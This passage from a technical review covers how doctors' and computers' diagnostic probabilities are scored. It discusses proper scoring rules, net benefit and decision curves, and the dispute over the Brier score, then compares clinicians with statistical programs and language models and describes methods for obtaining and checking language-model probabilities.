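∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p if the disease is present

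∫₀ᵖ 1/(1 − c) dc = −ln(1 − p) if it is absent

which is the logarithmic score without its minus sign. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, trace these formulas to a 1966 paper by Shuford and others, and their reading as averages over decisions to Mark Schervish in 1989. Any proper score for a yes-or-no question that gives a perfect forecast zero can be written this way, and it is strictly proper if it gives some weight to practically every threshold. The weight is the curvature of the convex curve that defines the score.

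The weights show what each score assumes about harm:

| Treatment threshold | A missed case, compared with an unnecessary treatment | Weight for the quadratic score | Weight for the logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad | 1 | 101 |
| 10% | 9 times as bad | 1 | 11 |
| 50% | Equally bad | 1 | 4 |
| 90% | One ninth as bad | 1 | 11 |

The non-error rate puts all its weight on a threshold of 50%, so it suits only decisions in which an unnecessary treatment and a missed disease are equally harmful. The quadratic score puts half its weight on thresholds above 50%, where an unnecessary treatment is the worse mistake, which is rare in medicine. The logarithmic score gives as much weight to very high thresholds as to the very low ones that matter for dangerous diseases.

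Ordinary scores do include the harm from mistakes, so the objection to them should instead be that they average over a range of harms that few doctors would recognise in any particular decision.

### Net benefit

The most common alternative in medicine is *net benefit*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006. It fixes a threshold t and counts the patients whom a program would send for treatment:

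net benefit = (treated patients with the disease − treated patients without it × t/(1 − t)) / all patients

The factor t/(1 − t) is the harm of one unnecessary treatment as a fraction of the benefit of one necessary treatment. At a threshold of 10%, it is 1/9.

Van Calster and colleagues calculated net benefit for ADNEX, the program for women with ovarian tumours. Of 894 women who had surgery, 434 had cancer. With a threshold of 10% for more extensive surgery, the possible strategies compare as follows:

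| Strategy | Women with cancer who have extensive surgery | Women without cancer who have it | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Extensive surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Extensive surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary operation but miss 20 cancers. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating unnecessarily, sparing 296 women is worth as much as finding 32.9 cancers. The net gain is therefore equivalent to finding 12.9 cancers, or 0.014 per woman. It is small because surgery for everyone is already a reasonable policy when half the women have cancer and a missed cancer is so much worse than an unnecessary operation.

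The threshold is a medical judgement, and doctors disagree about it. When Van Calster and colleagues discussed it with clinicians from several countries, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A *decision curve* allows for this disagreement by plotting net benefit against the threshold. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both simple strategies at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

Miscalibration can reduce the benefit. ADNEX understated the risks in these women, who had 23% more cancers than the sum of its probabilities. If a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation, the best cut-off for correct probabilities is 10%, but for ADNEX's probabilities it was 6%. A doctor who took ADNEX's probabilities at face value would have used the 10% cut-off and missed some cancers because the probabilities were too low.

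For a given threshold t, net benefit ranks programs in the same order as the average loss, since it equals the disease frequency minus the average loss divided by 1 − t. Of the two appendicitis programs, the one that gives 45% has a net benefit of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the one that gives 15% has a net benefit of zero. Multiplying the difference in net benefit by the 8 points that an operation saves a patient with appendicitis gives 0.5, the difference between the programs' losses. For a choice between two treatments, net benefit is thus Habbema and Hilden's measure on another scale.

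### The dispute over the Brier score

In 2017, Vickers, Melissa Assel and Daniel Sjoberg argued in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* that researchers should not use the score to decide whether doctors should adopt a program. Some had done so, including a team that used Brier scores to choose between models of the response to fertility treatment, then recommended the best-scoring models for helping doctors choose a dose.

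Their main example concerns cancer surgery. In 20% of patients the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes, and removing the nodes is a fairly minor procedure, while leaving diseased ones lets the cancer return. A surgeon can use one of two tests:

| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with spread whom the test detects | 95% | 50% |
| Patients without spread whom the test clears | 50% | 95% |
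| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit at a 20% threshold | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The Brier scores here count a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%. Using the actual risk after each result narrows the gap, but the specific test still scores better, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test. However, the specific test would miss half the patients whose cancer has spread, so any surgeon who thinks a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary procedure should prefer the sensitive test.

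Assel and colleagues found the same problem with programs that give probabilities. One program overstated everyone's risk and another understated it. The one that understated risk had a better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171) but a lower net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.148 against 0.158). Treating everyone had a Brier score of 0.80, far worse than any program's, but its net benefit of 0.158 was close to the best.

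These examples are correct, and they arise because the Brier score averages over all thresholds with equal weight. The two tests are equally good at a threshold of 20%. The sensitive test is better below it and the specific test is better above it, so 80% of the score's weight is on thresholds where the specific test is better. The score therefore compares the tests for a doctor whose threshold could be anything, which isn't true of the surgeon in the example.

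Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score has other uses, and have used it themselves early in model development. They acknowledge that net benefit requires a subjective judgement about thresholds, but argue that nobody can use a probability to choose a treatment without making that judgement.

### Scores for a range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues reply that the problem is the range of thresholds, which one can change. They average the loss only over thresholds that doctors consider plausible. For the two lymph-node tests, the average loss over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one. Over all thresholds, the losses are 0.205 and 0.070, so restricting the range is enough to rank the sensitive test first.

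The calculation raises every stated probability below 5% to 5% and lowers every one above 20% to 20%, then takes the two-outcome quadratic score. It subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same adjustment and divides by twice the width of the range, here 0.30. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of two, which does not affect the ranking. The resulting score is proper but not strictly proper, because it ignores differences among probabilities below 5% and among those above 20%.

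They applied this score to programs that predict breast cancer. Doctors can offer a preventive drug, tamoxifen, to women at high risk, but guidelines have set the risk threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. One program, adjusted to work best near 2%, had a Brier score of 0.0415 over all thresholds, much worse than the other three programs' 0.0263. But between 1.66% and 3%, its score was about 18% better than theirs. A developer who relied on the ordinary Brier score would have rejected the most useful program for this decision.

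*Weighted Brier Score*, by Zhu, Zheng and Chan, uses a smooth curve to weight thresholds instead of a fixed range. One of its curves peaks at a threshold of 12.5%, where a missed case is seven times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, and puts 98% of the weight on thresholds below 50%. Every threshold gets some weight, so the score remains strictly proper.

A simulation by Zhu and colleagues shows why both the weights and strict properness matter. Two correctly calibrated models had the same AUROC, 0.831, and the same ordinary Brier score, but one scored better when low thresholds had more weight (0.073 against 0.096, where lower is better). The researchers then distorted the better model's probabilities without moving any across the 30% threshold. Its net benefit at that threshold stayed at 0.384, but its weighted score worsened to 0.076.

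Researchers also disagree about what a single threshold means. Zhu and colleagues note that a young cancer patient may want aggressive surgery at a 10% risk of progression and an older one only at 20%, so calculating net benefit at one threshold for everyone misrepresents both. A decision curve shows net benefit at several thresholds, but each point is still calculated as if all patients shared the same one. A weighted score can represent a group of patients with different thresholds.

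Averaging net benefit itself is less straightforward, because net benefit counts each treated patient with the disease as 1 at every threshold. Flores and colleagues object that two men with prostate cancer may value survival equally but differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment, so successful treatment is worth less overall to the man who minds them more. *The continuous net benefit* (2026) nevertheless proposes a summary over a range of decisions to complement decision curves. The choice of scale should make little difference over a narrow range of low thresholds. Between 5% and 20%, averaging net benefit changes the relative weights of the losses by less than a fifth.

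The bounded and weighted scores largely resolve the dispute for yes-or-no questions. They meet the objection that the Brier score includes irrelevant thresholds, and they allow for uncertainty about which threshold is right. But someone still has to choose the range of thresholds or their weights, and should do so before seeing the results.

### Current guidance on choosing measures

In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures for programs that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They said a measure should be proper, and should either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen measures met both conditions, 14 met one, and only the F1 score met neither. The F1 score is popular in machine learning, but it ignores patients whom a program correctly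 identifies as healthy.

They recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUROC, to show how well the program separates patients with and without the disease
- a calibration plot
- net benefit with a decision curve, or another measure of clinical usefulness
- a plot of the stated probabilities for patients with the disease and for those without it

The quadratic and logarithmic scores are not on this list, although both are strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues think separate results for discrimination and calibration are more informative, because they show how to improve a program, and consider overall scores more useful for choosing between models. This advice is sensible for a program with one known purpose, but an overall score is still the better guide during development, when nobody yet knows which decisions the program will support.

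Researchers rarely evaluate models this way. Flores and colleagues had a language model examine 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers on yes-or-no classification reported accuracy. At the third, a health conference, the AUROC was the most common measure. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper score such as the Brier score. In *The Enemies of Reliable and Useful Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues call the state of the field poor and say that many models have little effect on care because nobody evaluates them.

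Net benefit, bounded scores and the 2025 guidance all deal with one disease at a time, and Flores and colleagues leave longer lists of outcomes to future work. A patient with abdominal pain may need an operation, antibiotics or only rest, and a single threshold cannot represent that choice. Habbema and Hilden's method can, because its table of losses may include any number of diseases and treatments. However, someone has to fill in the table, which took 60 hours for Pathfinder.

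## Clinicians' probabilities against the computer's

A doctor's probabilities can be scored the same way as a program's, but most doctors don't state any. In Marburg, the clinicians did as well as the computer at naming diseases, but they gave no probabilities to score. Other researchers have asked doctors for probabilities, though often about what will happen to a patient (prognosis) rather than which disease the patient has (diagnosis).

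### What a fair comparison needs

Clinicians and the computer must both give numerical probabilities for the same patients, using the same information, before anyone knows the correct diagnosis. The reference standard must be independent of both, unlike in the Pathfinder study, which used the expert's own opinion. The analysis should compare the two scores patient by patient.

Meyfroidt, Güiza and colleagues (2011), in *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery*, built a model at the university hospitals in Leuven, Belgium, to predict whether patients would leave intensive care the day after a heart operation. This is prognosis, but the same design would suit diagnosis. The researchers developed the model on 461 patients and tested it on 499 later ones. Four hours after each test patient arrived, a pop-up window asked the first nurse and the first physician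 who opened the patient's record for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that the patient would leave the next day. Staff could dismiss the window, but it came back every 15 minutes. The researchers excluded answers given more than six hours after arrival.

Even this comparison was uneven. The model used only the first four hours of data, so the clinicians had up to two hours more, and they could see things about the patient that were not in the computer. They could also put off answering about difficult patients. Nurses answered in time for 396 of the 499 patients and physicians for only 159, while the model produced a probability for everyone. Senior physicians decided when patients left, so the staff being tested may have influenced the outcome.

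How much the extra information matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. A hospital that wants to know whether a program would improve on its staff should let the staff use all the information they normally have. Someone who wants to know whether people or programs weigh evidence better should give both the same list of findings.

### Round numbers and stated zeros

Clinicians tend to estimate probabilities in round numbers. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on paper, using short descriptions of patients. Most of the median estimates were multiples of five.

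Rounding does little harm to a quadratic score. Rounding to the nearest 10% moves a probability by at most 5 percentage points, which adds at most 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected score in the two-outcome form. It also does little harm to the logarithmic score in the middle of the range, but a doctor who rounds 4% down to 0% receives an infinite penalty if the patient has the disease.

Morgan and colleagues changed every 0% to 0.1% and every 100% to 99.9% because they needed to calculate odds. A researcher who did this before applying the logarithmic score would give a doctor ln 0.001 = −6.91 for a patient who had a disease the doctor had put at 0%. If that happened once in 50 patients, it would lower the doctor's average by 0.138. Replacing 0% with 1% instead would lower it by 0.092. The doctor's answers are the same either way, so part of the score depends on the researcher's choice of replacement.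 Researchers would do better to offer finer options near the ends of the scale, such as "less than 1 in 1,000", and to tell doctors beforehand how a 0% answer will be scored.

Some language models also tend to give extreme probabilities. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether cancer drug trials would be completed. DeepSeek gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the overall completion rate. Recalibration with Platt's method improved DeepSeek's score to 0.148.

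### How well doctors estimate disease

In a 1992 study, physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease in 250 patients having an exercise test. They could predict how common the disease was in broad groups of patients, but they overestimated it where it was rare and underestimated it where it was common. The researchers took the true frequencies from published studies.

This pattern can appear even when a doctor's probabilities are reliable. Suppose a disease affects 10% of one group of patients and 50% of another group of the same size, and a doctor cannot tell the groups apart. The doctor's best estimate is then 30% for everyone. That estimate is reliable, since 30% of these patients have the disease, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second. Testing reliability requires grouping patients by the probability the doctor gave, as a calibration curve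 does.

The errors that Morgan and colleagues found are harder to excuse, because nearly all of them were overestimates. For a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a cough and faint breath sounds low on the right, the practitioners' median estimate of the probability of pneumonia was 80%, against 25–42% in the research literature. After a negative chest X-ray, the median estimate was still 50%, against 10–19% in the literature, and 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics anyway. For breast cancer in a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or special risk factors, the median estimate was 5%, against 0.2–0.3%.

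The survey also asked for a probability after each test result, so we can calculate how much weight practitioners gave the test. A practitioner who goes from 80% to 95% after a positive X-ray has raised the odds from 4 to 19, which multiplies them by 4.75. The correct multiplier, according to the literature, was about 2.6. For a positive exercise test, the median multiplier was 21, although it should have been between 2.0 and 2.7. If a patient's probability of heart disease is 3% before the test, a multiplier of 21 raises it to 39%, while the correct one raises it to about 7%. For urine cultures, the median multiplier was exactly right.

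Doctors also disagree with one another. Attia, Sibbritt and colleagues (2004), in *Generating pre-test probabilities*, mailed three patient descriptions to randomly chosen doctors in Australia and England, and 819 replied. The doctors estimated the probability of a diagnosis in two cases and the risk of a future stroke in the third. Their estimates for each case ranged from about 5% to 100%. For a woman with a painful, slightly swollen calf, 90% of the Australian doctors were at least 30 percentage points away from the "correct" 17% probability of a clot in a deep vein.

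That 17% came from a decision rule that adds up points for each finding. Her right calf was 2 cm larger than her left, and the rule counts swelling only when the difference is at least 3 cm. Attia and colleagues think this misled the doctors. But someone could also object to the rule, since a clot presumably does not become much more likely at exactly 3 cm. The study shows that doctors disagree with the rule and with each other, but it cannot show that the rule is better, because it treats the rule's answers as correct.

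Doctors' estimates can also be used as a program's input. The Leeds computer took its symptom frequencies from the records of real patients. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a later commentary on that work, reports that several researchers wanted to use subjective estimates instead, which would have made large surveys of patients unnecessary. The Leeds team tried this by asking clinicians how often each symptom occurs in each disease and giving the computer their answers. The computer was less accurate with these estimates than with the real frequencies. Judging by the multipliers in Morgan and colleagues' survey, this may be because independence Bayes multiplies the weights of all the findings together, so if a clinician overrates several of them, the errors multiply as well.

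### Forecasts of what will happen to patients

Shapiro's 1977 study of prognosis by rheumatologists found that the doctors' scores rose with their clinical experience, and that most of the computer methods then in use were less accurate than the best of the doctors. The second result is weaker than it sounds, because the top scorer in a group has usually had some luck and a patient cannot count on seeing the best doctor. A hospital would want to know how the computer compared with its typical doctor.

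The later surveys found much less benefit from experience. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, trainee and senior doctors gave similar answers. Attia and colleagues found no link between performance and years since graduation, and cardiologists were no better than other specialists even on chest pain. Experience may help more with forecasts about real patients in a doctor's own specialty than with written descriptions, where doctors mainly need to know how common a disease is.

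The Leuven study tested both the probabilities themselves and the order in which they put the patients. On the patients that each group of clinicians assessed in time, the results were:

| | Patients | Brier score, two-outcome form (clinicians / model) | AUROC (clinicians / model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 396 | 0.245 / 0.177 | 0.695 / 0.769 |
| Physicians | 159 | 0.216 / 0.166 | 0.758 / 0.777 |

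The model was clearly better than the nurses on both measures. Its advantage over the physicians was less certain (p = 0.055 for the Brier score), partly because the physicians had given probabilities for so few patients.

About 30% of all the test patients left intensive care the next day, so always predicting 30% would have scored about 0.21. If the proportion was similar among the patients the clinicians assessed, the nurses did worse than this and the physicians did no better. Yet the physicians ranked the patients almost as well as the model did. They seem to have had nearly as much useful information, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated, and recalibration might have removed most of their disadvantage.

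Other published figures suggest that the nurses' probabilities may have been too high on average. Meyfroidt and colleagues also report "scaled" Brier scores, which measure improvement over a baseline. On the same 396 patients, these were 1.35% for the nurses and 13% for the model. The two scores cannot share a baseline, because the nurses' figures imply one of 0.248 and the model's imply 0.203. A common version of the formula calculates the baseline from the average stated probability instead of the actual frequency. If the researchers used that version, the nurses' probabilities averaged either 46% or 54%, and the model's averaged about 28%. The nurses would then have been far too optimistic about patients leaving early. If their average was 46%, subtracting 16 percentage points from every answer to bring it down to 30% would have improved their Brier score by 0.16² = 0.026, a little over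 a third of the gap between their score and the model's.

A smaller study of people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, compared only how well a model and hospital physicians ranked patients by their risk of death. *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction* gives an AUROC of 0.852 for the model, which predicted death within 31 days, and 0.735 for the physicians. With 100 patients, the model's lead did not reach statistical significance in every comparison with the physicians.

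### Diagnostic rules and clinical judgement

The largest body of evidence on diagnosis concerns decision rules like the one for vein clots. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, searched the literature up to March 2013 for studies that had tested a rule and clinicians on the same patients. They found 31, covering 13 conditions and 46 comparisons. For each comparison, they asked how many patients the rule and the clinicians had each judged free of the disease, and how many of those patients actually had it.

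In 36 of the 46 comparisons, rules and clinicians missed similar proportions of cases, and in nine of these the rule also cleared more patients. Rules missed fewer cases in two comparisons, but only by sending more healthy people for tests or treatment. They missed more cases in the other eight, and one of these rules, the revised Geneva score for clots in the lung, also cleared fewer patients than the clinicians did.

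This result is much less favourable to statistical methods than those of earlier reviews, although those reviews often combined medicine with fields such as education and criminology. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found arose because the doctors and the rules used different thresholds. A rule with a low threshold, set so that it misses almost nobody, will clear fewer patients than a doctor with a higher threshold, even if both would rank the patients' risks in the same order.

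Proper scores would separate these two things, but in most cases nobody can calculate them from the published results. In 14 of the 31 studies, the clinicians gave only a diagnosis or a decision. In the other 17, they gave a probability or a risk group, but researchers often reduced the probabilities to "yes" or "no", using cut-offs of 15% or 20% for clots in the lung.

Suppose a doctor gives 100 patients a probability below 15%, and three of them have the disease. The two-outcome quadratic score for these patients is 0.029 if the doctor said 3% each time and 0.041 if the doctor said 14% each time, but the published table would be the same in both cases. Counting a "no" as 0% and a "yes" as 100% would not help, because the doctor never expressed that certainty.

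Sanders and colleagues also judged that 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Researchers who applied a rule to old records may have known the final diagnosis, which would favour the rule. In some studies, the rule's result helped determine the final diagnosis.

Clinicians may also answer differently when nothing depends on their answer. In two studies of ankle injuries, they could say that a patient had no fracture, knowing that an X-ray would follow or that they could order one. More patients would have been X-rayed under the rule than by the clinicians' own judgement. But in a randomized trial, where the decisions were real, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients without the rule and 79% with it.

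### Language models against clinicians

The first large comparison of a language model's numerical probabilities with clinicians' reused Morgan and colleagues' survey. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the survey's five cases 100 times each and compared its answers with those of the 553 practitioners. They again used the published estimates as the reference, because the invented patients had no actual diseases.

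When the reference is a probability, the square of an error is what it adds to the expected two-outcome quadratic score. The last column applies this to the median answers after a positive test result, using the middle of each reference range:

| Case | Reference | Median answer (clinicians / GPT-4) | Added penalty (clinicians / GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 95% / 95% | 0.16 / 0.16 |
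| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 50% / 8% | 0.19 / 0.00 |
| Heart disease | 2–11% | 70% / 69% | 0.40 / 0.39 |
| Urinary infection | 0–8% | 80% / 90% | 0.58 / 0.74 |
| Made-up disease | 2% | 95% / 2% | 0.86 / 0.00 |

The last case required only arithmetic. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, one with the disease and about 50 without it will test positive, so the probability of disease after a positive result is about 2%. GPT-4 got this right, while most clinicians were far off. In the urinary case, the man had bacteria in his urine but no symptoms of infection. Some clinicians accounted for this, but GPT-4 did not.

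Before any test and after negative results, GPT-4 had a lower average error than the clinicians in every case where they could be compared, partly because its answers varied less, as Rodman and colleagues explain. Before the urine test, for example, the clinicians' median estimate of 20% was closer to the true probability (0–1%) than GPT-4's 26%. But the middle half of the clinicians' estimates ranged from 10% to 50%, compared with 20% to 30% for GPT-4, so the clinicians had a larger average error, at 32 percentage points against 26.

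The two spreads measure different things, though, because one comes from 553 people and the other from asking a single program the same question repeatedly, which is more like asking one doctor 100 times. Inconsistency among doctors matters to patients, who usually see only one. But GPT-4's narrow spread is not evidence that its estimates for urinary infection were more accurate.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, later put the same five cases to a newer model, o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was modestly better than GPT-4 overall, and much better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians at estimating the probability of heart disease after a test. The clinicians' answers were again from 2018 and 2019. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on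 the reasoning tasks* (2024), notes that the model's training data ran to October 2023. Morgan and colleagues had published the reference answers in April 2021, so the model could have learned from them, which breaks the condition that neither side should know the answer beforehand.

Brodeur and colleagues also tested the later o1 model on 76 real emergency patients in Boston, using the final diagnosis from the full medical record as the reference. At the first assessment, o1 listed the right diagnosis or something very close to it for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior physicians. The physicians who graded the lists could hardly ever tell which came from the computer. This was a much fairer test than the paper's experiment with probabilities, which used five cases and no real patients, but it used ranked lists, so there were no probabilities to score.

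Most of the research on language models has the second limitation. In the 2025 review *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, 21 of 30 studies mainly counted correct diagnoses. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, from May 2026, eight clinicians and eleven models sorted 30 invented patients into three classes of cardiovascular risk, a task that is also closer to prognosis than to diagnosis. Five of the models agreed with the reference at least as well as the clinicians did as a group, but several models misplaced a patient by two classes, which no clinician did.

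In November 2026, Heston and Hwang's *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* compared Claude Opus 4.8 with that score on all 384 possible combinations of its findings. The study included no clinicians or real patients. Agreement with the score would also be weak evidence that the model's probabilities are good, because the score did worse than clinicians in Sanders and colleagues' review. None of these studies scored both clinicians' and computers' probabilities against the diseases that real patients turned out to have. Part of the difficulty is getting a usable number from a language model. As *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* points out, the probability a model gives to the next word is not the probability of a disease.

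### Combining the two

If a doctor says 80% and a computer says 40%, the simplest compromise is to average them. If the patient has the disease, the two-outcome quadratic scores, where lower is better, are 0.04 for the doctor and 0.36 for the computer. Picking one of the two at random would score 0.20 on average, while the averaged probability of 60% scores 0.16. This improvement is always a quarter of the squared difference between the two probabilities, whether or not the patient has the disease, so averaging has a better expected score than picking at random whenever the two probabilities differ.

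Averaging the clinicians' and the model's probabilities may still be worse than using the better of the two alone. In Leuven, the model's Brier score was 0.177, and the mean of the nurses' and the model's scores was 0.211. Averaging the nurses' probabilities with the model's would have beaten the model only if they differed by a root mean square of more than 37 percentage points. For the physicians, the difference would have had to be more than 32 points.

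Averaging also ignores whether the doctor and the computer have different evidence. Suppose a disease affects 25% of patients, and both put its probability at 70% for a particular patient. If they relied on the same findings, 70% is the right answer. If they relied on separate findings that are unrelated both among patients with the disease and among those without it, each set of findings multiplied the odds by 7, and together they raise the probability to 94%, though the average is still 70%. The only way to find out which case applies is to collect the doctor's and computer's probabilities for many patients and fit a formula that predicts the disease from both.

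One can also accept a prediction only when the clinician and the computer agree. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* examined 3,099 pairs of predictions about whether people with advanced cancer would die within three months, which is again prognosis. When the oncologists predicted death, they were right 34.8% of the time, and they identified 30% of the deaths. A model set to identify the same share was right 60.0% of the time. When both predicted death, they were right 68.6% of the time, but they identified only 12.5% of the deaths. Much of that improvement may come from being stricter, and raising the model's threshold until it also identified only 12.5% of the deaths might have worked just as well.

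Most studies of combined diagnosis measure only whether the final answer improved. In a large trial of the Leeds program in British hospitals, the accuracy of doctors' first diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The computer's probabilities may not have caused these improvements, because using the program also means recording findings systematically, and Sanders and colleagues note that structured forms may improve doctors' diagnoses without any computer. Their review found five comparisons between a rule alone and a rule plus judgement. The rule alone missed more cases than the combination in two of them, and in two others it missed about as many and cleared more patients. No study in the review compared the combination with judgement alone.

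Language models have produced clearer gains. In the randomized trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 75% on written cases with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians using it did no better than the AI by itself.

A clinician improves on a good program only by recognizing when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) studied 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. A reliable probability might be a better guide to which advice to doubt, but the study did not test one.

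## Obtaining and scoring probabilities from language models

The Leeds computer worked out each disease's probability from how common the disease was and how often it caused the patient's findings. A language model instead gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could follow the text so far. After a description of the woman with abdominal pain and the phrase "The most likely diagnosis is", it might give 45% to "acute", 30% to "appendicitis" and 2% to "cholecystitis". These are not the probabilities of diseases, because "acute" could begin several diagnoses and the numbers depend on how people write as well as on what the patient has.

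Researchers get diagnostic probabilities from language models in four main ways. They read off the word probabilities of candidate answers, ask the model to write a number, ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears, or train a model to output a probability for each option.

### Word probabilities

The evaluator supplies a list of disease names and calculates how likely the model is to write each one. To do this, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each name, then divides each result by the total for the list so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten candidate diagnoses for each case. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) scores the names of 49 diagnoses as continuations of a patient's description.

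For the same patient and model, the result depends on how the evaluator words the diagnoses. Suppose that after "acute" the model gives 80% to "appendicitis" and 15% to "cholecystitis". Multiplying by the 0.45 probability of "acute" gives 0.36 for "acute appendicitis" and 0.07 for "acute cholecystitis". Appendicitis then gets 0.36/0.43 = 84% if the list contains these two long names, but 0.30/0.32 = 94% if it contains the short ones.

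Asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of the letters A and B can avoid this problem. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* tested this on the records of 660 patients at an American medical centre. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an abnormal heart rhythm in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a sentence and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They compared the letter probabilities with percentages the models wrote out and with a conventional classifier trained on the same records.

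The letter probabilities were useless because they always fell between 32.3% and 33.7%, whatever the patient or disease. Their average AUROC was 0.499, no better than guessing. The calibration errors mostly reflect how far each disease's frequency was from 33%. For sepsis, the error was 0.07, slightly lower than the trained classifier's 0.09, while for heart failure it was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other.

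These were fairly small or old models reading a list of numbers, so the study shows only that word probabilities can fail completely. Feng and colleagues tested nine newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-K2.6, on published case reports. Once a case contained enough evidence to settle the diagnosis, the models gave the right disease an average probability between 0.70 and 0.86.

Reasoning complicates the method because once a model has written an argument for one disease, that disease's name tends to be the likely next word, however doubtful the argument. In Feng and colleagues' tests, switching on reasoning raised the calibration error in all seven models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the error rose from 31 to 74 percentage points. Part of the increase comes from answering too soon. This model gave its diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94% of cases with reasoning on, compared with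 37% with reasoning off.

The order of the findings also affects a language model's results, unlike those of a Bayesian program, which multiplies the same numbers whatever the order. When Feng and colleagues rearranged the early findings, between 29% and 53% of final outcomes changed, depending on the model. The word probabilities differed little once the model had received the same evidence, so differences in when it answered accounted for much of the change.

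### Asking for a number

Asking the model for a percentage is simpler than using its word probabilities, and it works even when a company does not reveal them. But the model writes "70%" the way it writes any other text. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, asks models for probabilities over a list of diagnoses and cautions that the answers do not measure the model's internal belief.

Small changes to the question can greatly change the answers. In the study of 660 patients, Llama3's written percentages for heart failure had a calibration error of 0.77. Since only 11% of the patients had heart failure, the model must usually have stated very high probabilities. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, the error fell to 0.01, a much larger change than that information seems to justify.

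Newer models are still overconfident. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 1,373 medical exam questions and asked for a probability for every option. With its usual level of reasoning, the model assigned its chosen answer an average probability of 97% but was right 83% of the time. In three quarters of its errors, it gave the chosen answer a probability of at least 90%.

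Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested for a different fault, a stated probability that omits some of what the model has drawn from the findings. Comparing the probabilities with the patients' diseases alone would not reveal this. They asked models for the probability of a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the probability omitted nothing, the decision would give no further information about whether the patient had the condition. Among patients given a probability of 30%, for example, those the model diagnosed would be no more likely to have the condition than the others.

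Using the models' decisions alongside their stated probabilities improved predictions for all four model versions on all four medical tasks. It reduced squared error by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout, and by 5–6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5. Recalibration did not remove the discrepancy between decisions and stated probabilities. The probabilities were also inconsistent with each other. A patient's probability of disease should equal the weighted average of the probabilities the model would give after learning one more fact, but the models' probabilities often differed widely from this average.

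Yamin and colleagues also told the models that a squared-error score would grade their answers. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as they did when the same question was asked twice, while those from Llama-4 Scout changed much more. Mentioning a proper score in a question does not reward a language model for better probabilities, as using one in training does.

### Asking many times

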